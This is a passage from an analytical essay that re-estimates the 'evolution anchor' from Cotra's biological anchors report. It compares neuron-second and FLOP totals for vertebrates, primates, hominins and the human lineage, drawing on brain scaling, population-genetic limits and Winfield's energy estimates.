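A vertebrate total can exceed Cotra's total for all animals only because Cotra's calculation counts nematodes and no fish. The blog's figures allow a fairer comparison because they use similar methods for vertebrates and for all animals. The blog estimates that all animals in history add up to 1 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, of which vertebrates account for roughly 8 to 14%. If every neuron did the same amount of computation, counting only vertebrates would lower the total by about one order of magnitude.

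Fish neurons probably do more computation than nematode neurons. The vertebrate total reaches 10^41 FLOP if each fish neuron performs between 45 and 150 FLOP/s. At 1 FLOP/s per synapse, the low end of what Cotra's figures imply, 150 synapses per neuron would be enough. A nematode has about 25 per neuron and a human at least 1,000, so a fish could plausibly have that many. If the total mass of fish were only a tenth as large, each neuron would need up to 1,500 synapses. Starting with the vertebrates therefore doesn't reliably give a figure below Cotra's.

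### How primate brains gain neurons

The case for starting with the primates comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who with her colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of many mammals. Brain size varies about 100,000-fold among mammals. According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, comparative studies had traditionally relied on the brain's volume or surface area. They assumed that all mammalian brains were scaled versions of one model, so size would indicate the number of neurons.

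Her method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a liquid in which cells are easy to count. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved tissue in a salty detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, and then collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so a count from a few small, well-mixed samples gives the number of cells in the whole structure. A stain that attaches to the nuclei of neurons then distinguishes neurons from other cells. The method gives results similar to those of stereology, an older technique based on sampling slices of tissue, but takes less time.

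The dataset in *All brains are made of this* covers 27 species, including twelve primates, nine rodents and five from the group that contains shrews and moles. The table gives some of the rodent and primate counts that Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues obtained.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 110 million |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 21 million |
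| Marmoset | 7.8 g | 630 million | 81 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 73 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 57 million |

A capybara, the largest rodent, has a brain almost as heavy as a macaque's but only a quarter as many neurons. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, so each gram of their brains contains fewer of them. Among primates, average neuron size changes little, and the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain mass.

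In mathematical form, where *N* is the number of neurons:

rodents: brain mass ∝ *N*^1.55

primates: brain mass ∝ *N*^1.0, approximately

Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only ten or eleven times as heavy. If the rodent rule held far beyond the size of any living rodent, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh more than 35 kilograms. Scaling up a macaque brain in proportion to its number of neurons gives about 1.2 kilograms, not far from the human figure of 1.5.

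Primates seem to have departed from the brain scaling rule of early mammals, which rodents still follow. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that rodents and their relatives share their scaling rules with two distantly related groups, the afrotherians (which include elephants and tenrecs) and the artiodactyls (which include pigs and antelopes). Primates are more closely related to rodents than either group is, yet they follow a markedly different rule. The simplest explanation is that the rule changed in the line leading to primates.

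That departure probably came before the last common ancestor of living primates, 65 to 80 million years ago. Galagos, small nocturnal animals whose line separated from that of monkeys and apes very early in primate history, also fit the primate rule. A count that takes the new rule as given should therefore start about 65 million years ago.

### What a primate start assumes

Starting from this point assumes that the hard part was finding a brain design that scales, and that all that remained was for brains to get bigger. The human neuron count partly supports this, since our brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. No further change in how neurons scale seems to have been necessary.

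But primate brains also differ from other mammalian brains in structure. Bennett (2024) lists a new region of the prefrontal cortex in early primates, along with new areas further back in the cortex and direct connections from the motor cortex. He links this stage to understanding other minds, learning by imitation and anticipating future needs. If those additions were important, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would still lack something, even if an animal could carry it. Neuron counts can't show whether they were, because they don't measure how the neurons are connected.

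Another difficulty is that the primate advantage solves a problem specific to living tissue. If an animal's neurons get larger as their number increases, its brain soon becomes too heavy to carry and feed. Simulated neurons don't grow this way, so a designer working in software doesn't face the problem. The scaling rule may explain why primates, rather than rodents, could reach human numbers of neurons, but it gives no reason to think that earlier steps, such as building the first vertebrate brain or the first neocortex, would be easy for a designer.

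Crows and parrots match many primates on tests of intelligence, although their lineage split from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago. This is an objection to starting the count with the primates.

### A primate total

A count of primates is harder to find than a count of fish, because no estimate of the world's primate population seems to exist. The number of wild mammals provides an upper limit, and Reducing Suffering puts it at 10^11 to 10^12. The upper end comes from multiplying an estimate for birds by 2.25, a ratio based on British surveys. Eukaryote Writes Blog multiplies the full range by the number of neurons in a rabbit, about 5 × 10^8, to get 4.9 × 10^19 to 4.9 × 10^20 neurons for all wild mammals.

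Over 65 million years, or 2.05 × 10^15 seconds, that comes to 10^35 to 10^36 neuron-seconds. At the human rate, the total is 10^39 to 10^40 FLOP. Wild primates are a small part of the world's mammals, so a primate total should be well below this.

A more direct estimate starts from the land where primates live. Reducing Suffering gives the area of tropical forest and woodland in 1990 as 14.5 million square kilometres. Suppose that each square kilometre supports between 10 and 100 primates on average. This density is an assumption, not a measurement, but it gives a population between 1.5 × 10^8 and 1.5 × 10^9. With the neuron count of a marmoset at the low end and a macaque at the high end, the calculation is:

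low: 1.5 × 10^8 primates × 6.3 × 10^8 neurons × 2.05 × 10^15 seconds = 2 × 10^32 neuron-seconds

high: 1.5 × 10^9 primates × 6.4 × 10^9 neurons × 2.05 × 10^15 seconds = 2 × 10^34 neuron-seconds

At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the primate total is between 2 × 10^36 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP, 500 to 50,000 times less than the evolution anchor.

The upper end may be nearer the truth. Eukaryote Writes Blog first used the mouse as its typical mammal, but changed to the rabbit because the result conflicted with its rough estimate for primates alone. A mouse has about 7 × 10^7 neurons, so 10^11 mouse-like mammals would have 7 × 10^18. The blog's primate estimate was presumably at least that large, which would put it near or above the top of the range here. But that estimate may have included humans, and the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 had about 6 × 10^20 neurons in total, more than the blog's figure for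 all wild mammals.

Past conditions could raise or lower the total. Tropical forest covered more of the Earth early in primate history than it does now, which would mean more primates. But the first primates were small, and many probably had fewer neurons than a marmoset. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which re-estimates Cotra's anchor from thermodynamics, warns that limits on the quantities in such calculations are hard to set and sometimes arbitrary. Primate density is a good example, and a tenfold error in it would change the total tenfold.

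| Animals counted | Neurons alive at one time | Neuron-seconds | FLOP at 30 FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP at 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, 500 million years | 4 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^38 to 2 × 10^39 | 2 to 7 × 10^40 | 7 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
| Vertebrates, with a tenth of the fish mass | 4 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^37 to 2 × 10^38 | 2 to 7 × 10^39 | 7 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^42 |
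| All wild mammals, 65 million years | 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 | 10^35 to 10^36 | 3 × 10^36 to 3 × 10^37 | 10^39 to 10^40 |
| Primates, 65 million years | 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^34 | 6 × 10^33 to 6 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^38 |

Unlike the vertebrate total, the primate total stays below 10^41 FLOP at either conversion rate, and so does the upper limit from all wild mammals. The difference between the vertebrate and primate totals comes mainly from which animals are counted. Starting 65 million years ago instead of 500 million shortens the period by a factor of about eight, while leaving out fish and other non-primates reduces the total by a factor of at least several hundred, even with the lower estimate of fish mass.

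## Counting from the growth of the hominin brain

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only 6 to 7 million years ago, and only humans do science. This difference therefore arose in about 250,000 generations, in populations far smaller than those of fish or insects. There is good reason to count only this period if the question is how evolution produced the ability to do science, rather than sight or trial-and-error learning.

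Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), uses the hominin record to infer how hard it is to improve a mind. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, or ways of processing information. If a larger brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, the path from early hominins to humans would probably have been much shorter, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

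He infers from the brain's growth that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile than before. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if the algorithms had only let a smaller brain do the same work, selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that progress became harder. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with an ape-sized brain. He thinks tools, campfires and brain sizes suggest steady or slightly accelerating improvement, though he admits that this is only an impression.

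The number of generations also limits how complicated the change can have been. Suppose mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A. Selection can't favour B until A has become common, so such changes have to happen one after another. For a mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, Yudkowsky gives two standard results:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

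generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through it, which takes 875 generations. Six million years at 25 years per generation is 240,000 generations, enough for about 270 such changes one after another. Many unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, but there was little time to build a new organ from parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky thinks this is why a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex.

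### How the brain grew

The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). By the late Palaeolithic (Old Stone Age), the average for *Homo sapiens* had reached 1,499 millilitres. The later figures in the table come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

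| Hominin | Brain volume in millilitres |
|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | about 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | about 450 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 430 |
| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 to 1,500 |

Hominin brain volume grew roughly fourfold over seven million years, or threefold over the last four million, but it didn't grow in every lineage. *Homo floresiensis* lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, so volume is an imperfect guide to ability.

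Researchers disagree about whether the growth was gradual. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected 285 measurements of skull capacity and 431 estimates of body mass. Many of the fossils have uncertain dates, body masses or species labels, and the family tree is also uncertain, so they built 1,000 versions of the dataset, paired them with 1,000 possible trees, and ran each statistical model on all the pairs. The models separated change over time within a species from differences between species.

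Within species, brains grew relative to body mass over time. This growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Once the models accounted for growth within species, there was no further trend towards larger brains in later species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) had also found that accelerating growth fitted the hominin data best.

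*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* takes the opposite view. It points to long periods without change, both within regions and across the Old World, and argues that processes within species would have produced a smoother increase. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) sorted the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years and found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, and again from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago.

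These results conflict less than they seem to, because Püschel and colleagues fit a single trend to each species. That method can show that growth took place within species but would not reveal a pause partway through. If Gingerich's phases are right, nearly all the growth took about 1.2 million years. It did not require unusually fast evolution, since the typical change per generation, 0.15 standard deviations, almost matches what biologists measure in living populations.

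### What drove the growth

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, tested possible causes of the increase in brain size with a mathematical model. Simulated females divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body as they grow. A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. A large brain makes up for this by providing skills that help a female obtain energy alone, with a partner, or in competition with others.

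Brains of human size evolved when females faced mostly ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, and when learning remained beneficial as skill increased. González-Forero suggests that these benefits might continue if skilled individuals can keep learning from knowledge that others have accumulated. Competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but the resulting brains used too much energy to last. Cooperation limited brain size because an individual could rely on a partner's brain.

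In this model, selection favours more egg follicles, which raise fertility. It increases brain size only indirectly, because the way the body develops links brain size to follicle numbers late in development. If real hominins evolved this way, much of the selection in the period was not a search for intelligence, even though it produced intelligence.

The model shows that this explanation could work, but not that it is correct. It reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, but only after González-Forero chooses different mixes of challenges and learning conditions for different species. The result also depends on the ancestors' genes, and with some starting genes the brain shrinks instead. The model doesn't represent culture explicitly. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) propose turning rival explanations into models of this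 kind and comparing how well their predictions match the fossils to choose between them.

Climate is one such rival. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) links the largest jump, an 80% increase in skull capacity with the appearance of *Homo erectus*, to the period when short-lived lakes covered the most of the East African Rift. The timing suggests a link, but a single jump can't establish a cause.

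### The hominin total

Applied to the whole 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, the pre-agricultural limits from Shulman and Bostrom of 10^7 people and 10^11 neurons each give a ceiling:

10^7 people × 10^11 neurons × 1.9 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^32 neuron-seconds

At the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, this comes to 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Very simple neuron models that need only 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron would make the total ten times smaller.

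Early hominins had smaller brains, which lowers the total by a factor of about three. Suppose the average brain volume was 400 millilitres until 2 million years ago, then rose from 450 to 810 during Gingerich's first phase of growth and from 810 to 1,400 during the second. The average over 6 million years is then about 560 millilitres, or 40% of a modern brain. By the primate scaling rule, the average hominin therefore had about 40% of a modern human's 86 billion neurons. The corrected ceiling is about 6 × 10^31 neuron-seconds, or 6 × 10^35 FLOP.

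Population is much more uncertain. The figure of 10^7 is a limit for people who had already spread across several continents. For most of the period, hominins lived only in Africa, probably in much smaller numbers. Using 10^4, a common figure in genetics, gives totals a thousand times lower.

That lower figure is the effective population size, not a count of people. It is the size of an idealised population, constant in number and mating at random, in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as in the real one. Children and adults who never breed hardly affect it, but a simulation would have to run their brains too. Population crashes reduce it sharply. A population that numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one has an average of about 90,000 members but an effective size of only about 9,200. A neuron count should use the average number of members, so 10^4 is better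 treated as a floor.

Geneticists estimate effective size from the genetic differences between living people. In the simplest model, the share of DNA sites at which two copies of the genome differ equals four times the effective size times the mutation rate. In humans, that share is about one in 1,000. A mutation rate of 2.5 × 10^-8 per site per generation gives an effective size of 10,000, and half that rate gives 20,000. The lower rate is closer to what comparisons of parents and children show. Estimates for the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees are usually several times larger.

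Geneticists also dispute whether our ancestors fell to little more than 1,000 breeding adults for about 100,000 years, some 900,000 years ago. Such a crash would have greatly lowered the effective population size, but it would hardly change the number of neuron-seconds because it covers only about 2% of the time since the split.

| Count | Neuron-seconds, 10^7 people | FLOP, 10^7 people | Neuron-seconds, 10^4 people | FLOP, 10^4 people |
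|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since the split, modern brains throughout | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Since the split, corrected for brain size | 6 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Last 2 million years, corrected for brain size | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^32 |

Counting from the main growth of the brain instead of from the split only halves the corrected total, because the larger brains evolved late. All these totals are between 50,000 and about 300 million times smaller than the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. The 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 would take just over 3,000 years to produce as many neuron-seconds as the corrected ceiling, and just over three years to match the corrected count for 10^4 people. Even the smallest total is about three billion times the computation used to train AlphaStar.

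### How much selection could change

Population geneticists can measure the search by calculating how much genetic change selection could have made in the available generations, rather than by counting neurons. A beneficial gene variant spreads only if its carriers leave more offspring than others. If the population stays the same size, the others must leave too few to replace themselves, and a species that has few young can sustain only a limited number of such losses.

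The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a limit in 1957, and *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) explains the calculation. Suppose a variant starts as one in every 10,000 copies of a gene. By the time it has replaced the alternative, the losses add up to 9.2 times the population if a single copy gives the full benefit, and to 18.4 times if one copy gives half the benefit of two. Stronger selection doesn't change the total, because it causes more losses per generation over fewer generations. Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical total. If selection can remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement then takes 300 generations.

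At that rate, 240,000 generations allow about 800 replacements in the human line. Nelson gets roughly 3,300 adaptive differences between humans and chimpanzees because he allows up to 500,000 generations and counts changes in both lines. The two species differ at about 30 million sites in their DNA, so if Haldane's limit holds, nearly all those differences must have spread by chance.

Nelson thinks the limit still holds, but biologists have disputed it for decades. Darlington (1977) argued in *The cost of evolution and the imprecision of adaptation* that the cost is heavy but lower than Haldane had estimated. Kimura (1995) pointed out in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* that Haldane had assumed an infinite population. In a small one, chance can cancel the effect of selection, which makes adaptation even harder.

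One argument for the limit has a clear weakness because it relies on an individual that would never exist. Nelson takes the argument from the biologist George Williams and imagines 10,000 genes under selection at once. The average individual carries the worse version of 1,000 of them, and each reduces its number of offspring by 1%. An individual with the better version of every gene would leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average, which is impossible for a mammal. If the genes vary independently, though, most individuals carry between 940 and 1,060 of the worse versions. One with 940 would leave only about 1.8 times as many offspring as the average, which a mammal can easily manage.

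Later authors expressed the limit in bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 offspring, of which two survive to breed, so selection keeps one in eight and supplies at most three bits. The essay puts the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar result from 1995, that genetic information about any part of an organism can grow only as fast as the selection pressure on that part allows. For hominins, one bit per generation comes to 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes.

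This limit now looks too strict. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* concludes that Worden's figure, also on the order of one bit, was either wrong or needed further assumptions. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain what went wrong with the early limits and prove a more general one. They define information by how far selection shifts the odds of each evolutionary outcome away from what chance alone would produce. If selection guarantees one particular letter at a site where all four letters of DNA were equally likely, it has added two bits. Their limit is:

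information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring. The factor *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents, and 1 for asexual reproduction.

The early limits lacked the factor *N* because they did not account for chance. To guarantee that a variant takes over in a single generation, selection must stop everyone without it from breeding, which is a very large reproductive loss. But chance alone eventually makes any new variant either universal or extinct. Weak selection only has to shift those odds slightly, and it can do so at thousands of sites at once with very little reproductive loss.

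For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10^4 and a *C* of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 1.4 × 10^8 bits over 240,000 generations.

| Limit | Rate | Total for the hominin line |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | one replacement per 300 generations | 800 replacements, or 1,600 bits at two bits each |
| One bit per generation | 1 bit per generation | 240,000 bits |
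| Hledík and colleagues | up to 600 bits per generation | up to 1.4 × 10^8 bits |

Hledík and colleagues doubt that human evolution came close to their limit. They worked through a similar example, in which selection shapes a tenth of the genome in a million generations, and considered it unlikely. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The limit covers every trait, including disease resistance, so only part of the information can concern the brain.

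The three limits span about five orders of magnitude, so they can't show how much of the brain's design is new. Baum estimated the whole program in human DNA at 80 million bits. Hominin evolution could have written at most 0.3% of that under the one-bit limit, but all of it under the newest limit. Baum's argument against blind guessing applies here too. With 10^7 people in each generation, there were fewer than 3 × 10^12 candidates, enough to find a program of only about 41 bits by trying every possibility.

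The share of available selection that acted on the brain matters as much as the limit itself. Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that competition between hominins came to depend far more on brains than competition between other animals does. In his example, selection on brains is a thousand times stronger during the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*, which makes the total for that period comparable to all the selection on brains since multicellular life began. He doesn't claim the increase was that large, but the example shows that a short period can contain a large share of the search.

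### Two objections

The last change may have been easy only because of the brain it started from. Yudkowsky himself calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence", since the two species share nearly all of their brain structure. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests that the ape brain happened to be close to an easy improvement that led to a series of others without any increase in selection. In slides on the same question, Shulman suggests that the lucky step may have come much earlier. The simple nervous system from which human, crow and octopus brains all evolved may have been unusually easy to extend, and intelligent observers would find such a system in their past however rare it was.

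A defender of the late start can reply that engineers might reach the ape level by some other route, and the hominin total would then indicate how much remains. Yudkowsky makes a similar point. If engineers needed eighty years to build an artificial *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer over the first part. He accepts that engineers might find the early steps easy and the last one hard, but sees no evidence for it. The defender's reply works only if the engineers' ape-level system can be improved as an ape brain could. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs beat humans by methods that don't carry over to other tasks, and a program could match an ape in the same limited way. The hominin total therefore measures how much search the last stage takes for someone who already has something like an ape brain.

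The other objection is that much of the difference between humans and apes may be accumulated culture. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn through speech and writing, so a moon landing is poor evidence of what one brain can do. Yudkowsky considers whether hominins crossed a threshold once, when a small change in the brain let them accumulate knowledge, with an enormous effect. He replies that culture needs a brain that can use it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Brain growth and culture may also have driven each other, which would fit the faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species. If culture explains most of the gap in achievement, the genetic change was smaller than that gap implies, but a search that reproduced only the genetic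 change would end with people who had no science yet, as was true of *Homo sapiens* for most of its history.

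## Whether the date or the animals counted moves the estimate

Moving the starting date from 1 billion to 6 million years ago divides the duration by about 170, and the total falls by the same factor if the same animals are counted. But the corrected totals for hominins are at least 150,000 times smaller than the evolution anchor, and most of that gap comes from dropping every animal except our own ancestors.

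The hominin totals can't separate the two effects, because they change the date and the animals together. That would take a count that follows the human line back to its beginning. The roboticist Alan Winfield made such a count in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), though he measured energy instead of computation.

### Energy used along the human line

Winfield wanted to challenge the assumption that artificial evolution would play a large part in building superintelligent machines. He expected the process to need a prohibitive amount of energy. To gauge how much, he estimated lower and upper bounds on the energy natural evolution had used to produce humans.

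The lower bound includes only animals in the human lineage. Winfield divides the history of that lineage into seven stages, based on the common ancestors that Richard Dawkins describes in *The Ancestor's Tale*. For each stage, he estimates how much energy one animal used per day, how old it was when it reproduced, and how many animals were in the ancestral population. He calculates energy use with Kleiber's law, which relates it to body mass.

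Winfield admits that the population sizes are little more than guesses. A population that was too small would have lacked genetic diversity, while a very large one would make no sense for animals that could reach only a limited number of mates.

The energy for each stage is:

energy = energy per animal per day × days to reproduction × generations × population

For the hominid stage, which covers the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, Winfield assumes 8,500 kilojoules a day, reproduction at 15 years, 400,000 generations and 1,000 individuals:

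8,500 kJ × 5,475 days × 400,000 × 1,000 = 1.86 × 10^16 kJ

One exajoule (EJ) is 10^18 joules, or 10^15 kilojoules, so this comes to 18.6 EJ. Winfield's table gives 186 EJ. His figures for the other six stages are also ten times what his inputs imply, so the cause is probably a single error in converting units.

| Stage | Duration in millions of years | Population | Published energy in EJ | Recomputed energy in EJ |
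|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 6 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primate | 20 | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammal | 150 | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrate | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrate | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organism | 100 | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organism | 3,000 | 100 million | 109 | 10.9 |
| Total | | | about 8,000 | about 790 |

The correction lowers the total but leaves the ratios between the stages unchanged. People used 539 EJ of primary energy in 2010, so the published total equals about 15 years of human energy use at that rate, and the recomputed total about a year and a half.

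Winfield's upper bound is all the energy that living things have ever captured through photosynthesis. He assumes 3,000 EJ a year since plants spread across the land about 390 million years ago, and 1,500 EJ a year for the 3 billion years before that, when nearly all photosynthesis took place in the sea. The total is 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, and the arithmetic is correct. This is about 700 million times the published lower bound and 7 billion times the recomputed one.

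By Winfield's figures, photosynthesis over the last 6 million years captured about 1.8 × 10^10 EJ, roughly a three-hundredth of his full total. Starting the count at this later date while still including all life therefore lowers the estimate by two and a half orders of magnitude, compared with almost ten for keeping the early date and counting only human ancestors.

Within the human line, mammals account for 69% of the energy and hominids for only 2%. Each hominid used 8.5 times as much energy as one of Winfield's mammals, but he assumes ten times as many mammals, and their stage lasted 25 times as long. Energy is a poor measure of what brains contributed, though, because the rest of the body uses most of it.

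### The two choices in FLOP

Replacing each animal's energy use with a number of neurons lets us use Winfield's populations and durations to calculate a total in neuron-seconds as well. For hominids, the table below uses the average of 34 billion neurons implied by the growth of the brain since the split. For earlier stages, it uses living animals as stand-ins: a macaque for primates, a rat for mammals, a zebrafish for both vertebrate stages and a nematode for the first multi-celled animals.

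| Stage | Neurons per animal | Neuron-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 3.4 × 10^10 | 6.5 × 10^27 |
| Primate | 6.4 × 10^9 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| Mammal | 2 × 10^8 | 9.5 × 10^27 |
| Land and sea vertebrates | 5 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Multi-celled organism | 302 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 2.1 × 10^28 |

The zebrafish may be a poor stand-in for early reptiles, but assuming ten times as many neurons in both vertebrate stages would raise the total by less than a third.

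The lineage-only totals below use the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. That rate is based on a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, Joe Carlsmith's preferred figure in his 2020 survey of existing estimates, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also adopts. The all-animals totals use Cotra's 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 FLOP/s each, but not her rounded-down duration.

| Animals counted | From the first neurons, 600 million years ago | From the hominin split, 6 million years ago | Reduction from the later date |
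|---|---|---|---|
| All animals | 2 × 10^41 FLOP | 2 × 10^39 FLOP | 100-fold |
| Human ancestors only | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 7 × 10^31 FLOP | 3-fold |
| Reduction from dropping other animals | 900 million-fold | 30 million-fold | |

Dating the first neurons to 1 billion years ago would hardly change the lineage-only total, because the earliest animals had such small nervous systems.

A population of 1,000 hominins is very low, a tenth of the effective population size geneticists commonly use. But even with the ceiling of 10 million people throughout the 6 million years, the hominin total is 6 × 10^35 FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the total for all animals over the same period. At any plausible population size, therefore, dropping the other animals changes the estimate more than moving the date does.

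Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that Carlsmith's survey covers estimates for the human brain from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If a different figure reflected a different amount of computation per synapse, it would shift both rows of the table by about the same factor, since worms and humans both have synapses, and the comparison between the rows would still hold.

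### Why the date matters so little along the human line

In the all-animals count, every million years adds about the same amount, because Cotra assumes that the number of worms has stayed roughly constant. Along the human line, later periods add more. The average hominin had about 170 times as many neurons as a rat and nearly 7,000 times as many as a zebrafish. With populations of equal size, 6 million years of hominins add about as many neuron-seconds as a billion years of rat-like ancestors.

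Winfield's population sizes weaken this effect. He assumes ten times as many mammals as hominids, so the mammal stage contributes somewhat more than the hominid stage in the table. If he had assumed 10,000 hominids instead of 1,000 and nothing else changed, hominids would supply 82% of the lineage-only total, and starting the count with them would reduce that total by a factor of only 1.2.

The late brains dominate the lineage-only total unless earlier ancestral populations were many times larger than the hominin one. Small animals usually have larger populations than big ones, so a million rat-like ancestors alive at a time is plausible. In that case, the mammal stage would contribute far more than everything after it, and starting with the hominins would reduce the total about 150-fold.

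The choice of animals would still matter more than the date. With a million early mammals, the lineage-only total from the first neurons rises to about 10^34 FLOP, some 20 million times less than the total for all animals.

### Rivals, prey and food plants

A count of only our direct ancestors leaves out the animals and plants they ate, fled from and competed with. Winfield therefore calls his total a lower bound. He sees no problem with leaving out lungfish or starfish after their lines separated from ours. He considers it more controversial to leave out insects and plants, because our ancestors depended on both for food and many flowering plants depend on insects for pollination.

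The dependence goes beyond food. Organisms adapt to their surroundings but also change them, which biologists call niche construction. When one species changes, it can alter the problems its neighbours face, and their responses then alter its own. On Winfield's account, complexity seems to arise from such arms races, so a simulation of one lineage in a fixed world might never get far. He thinks nobody can know how much of the Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve, because the influences of species on one another are almost certainly impossible to untangle.

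Experiments support the general idea that evolving opponents matter. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. The researchers added an instruction, which programs could acquire by mutation, for attacking and eating other programs. They compared populations that could evolve predators with populations that couldn't. They measured intelligence as the share of a program's actions that relied on information from its sensors, and concluded that coevolution with predators promoted intelligence in prey.

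Parasites can have a similar effect. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, studied digital hosts and parasites that evolved together. Coevolution led to more complex traits and to genomes that were better able to evolve further. The second result bears on Baum's argument that evolution became a more efficient search over time. If parasites contributed to that efficiency, a count that excludes them leaves out part of what produced it.

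The same pattern appears with real molecules. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a long experiment that began with a single type of self-copying RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information much as DNA does. Parasitic RNAs arose from it, and both hosts and parasites kept evolving into new types. In an earlier experiment, in which hosts seldom met parasites, the host RNA evolved in one direction and its evolution soon slowed.

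These results give a reason to doubt that our ancestors would have evolved the same way among neighbours that never changed. They are still some distance from human intelligence, since a program that reacts to its sensors more often is not yet reasoning, and RNA has no behaviour.

These experiments are weaker evidence for counting every animal. Their predators and parasites lived alongside the populations they shaped, whereas most of the nematodes in Cotra's total never came near a human ancestor. A count of neurons also leaves out plants and microbes, however much they influenced our line. If interaction is the reason for counting a species, the count should cover the species in our ancestors' food webs, including those that aren't animals.

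The opposing view is that most of this activity was irrelevant to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom argue this about the contest between immune systems and parasites. The parasite experiments complicate their example, because a contest over infection can also affect how well a genome evolves. But an engineer might get the same benefit with fewer resources by testing candidates and changing the test whenever they begin to master it.

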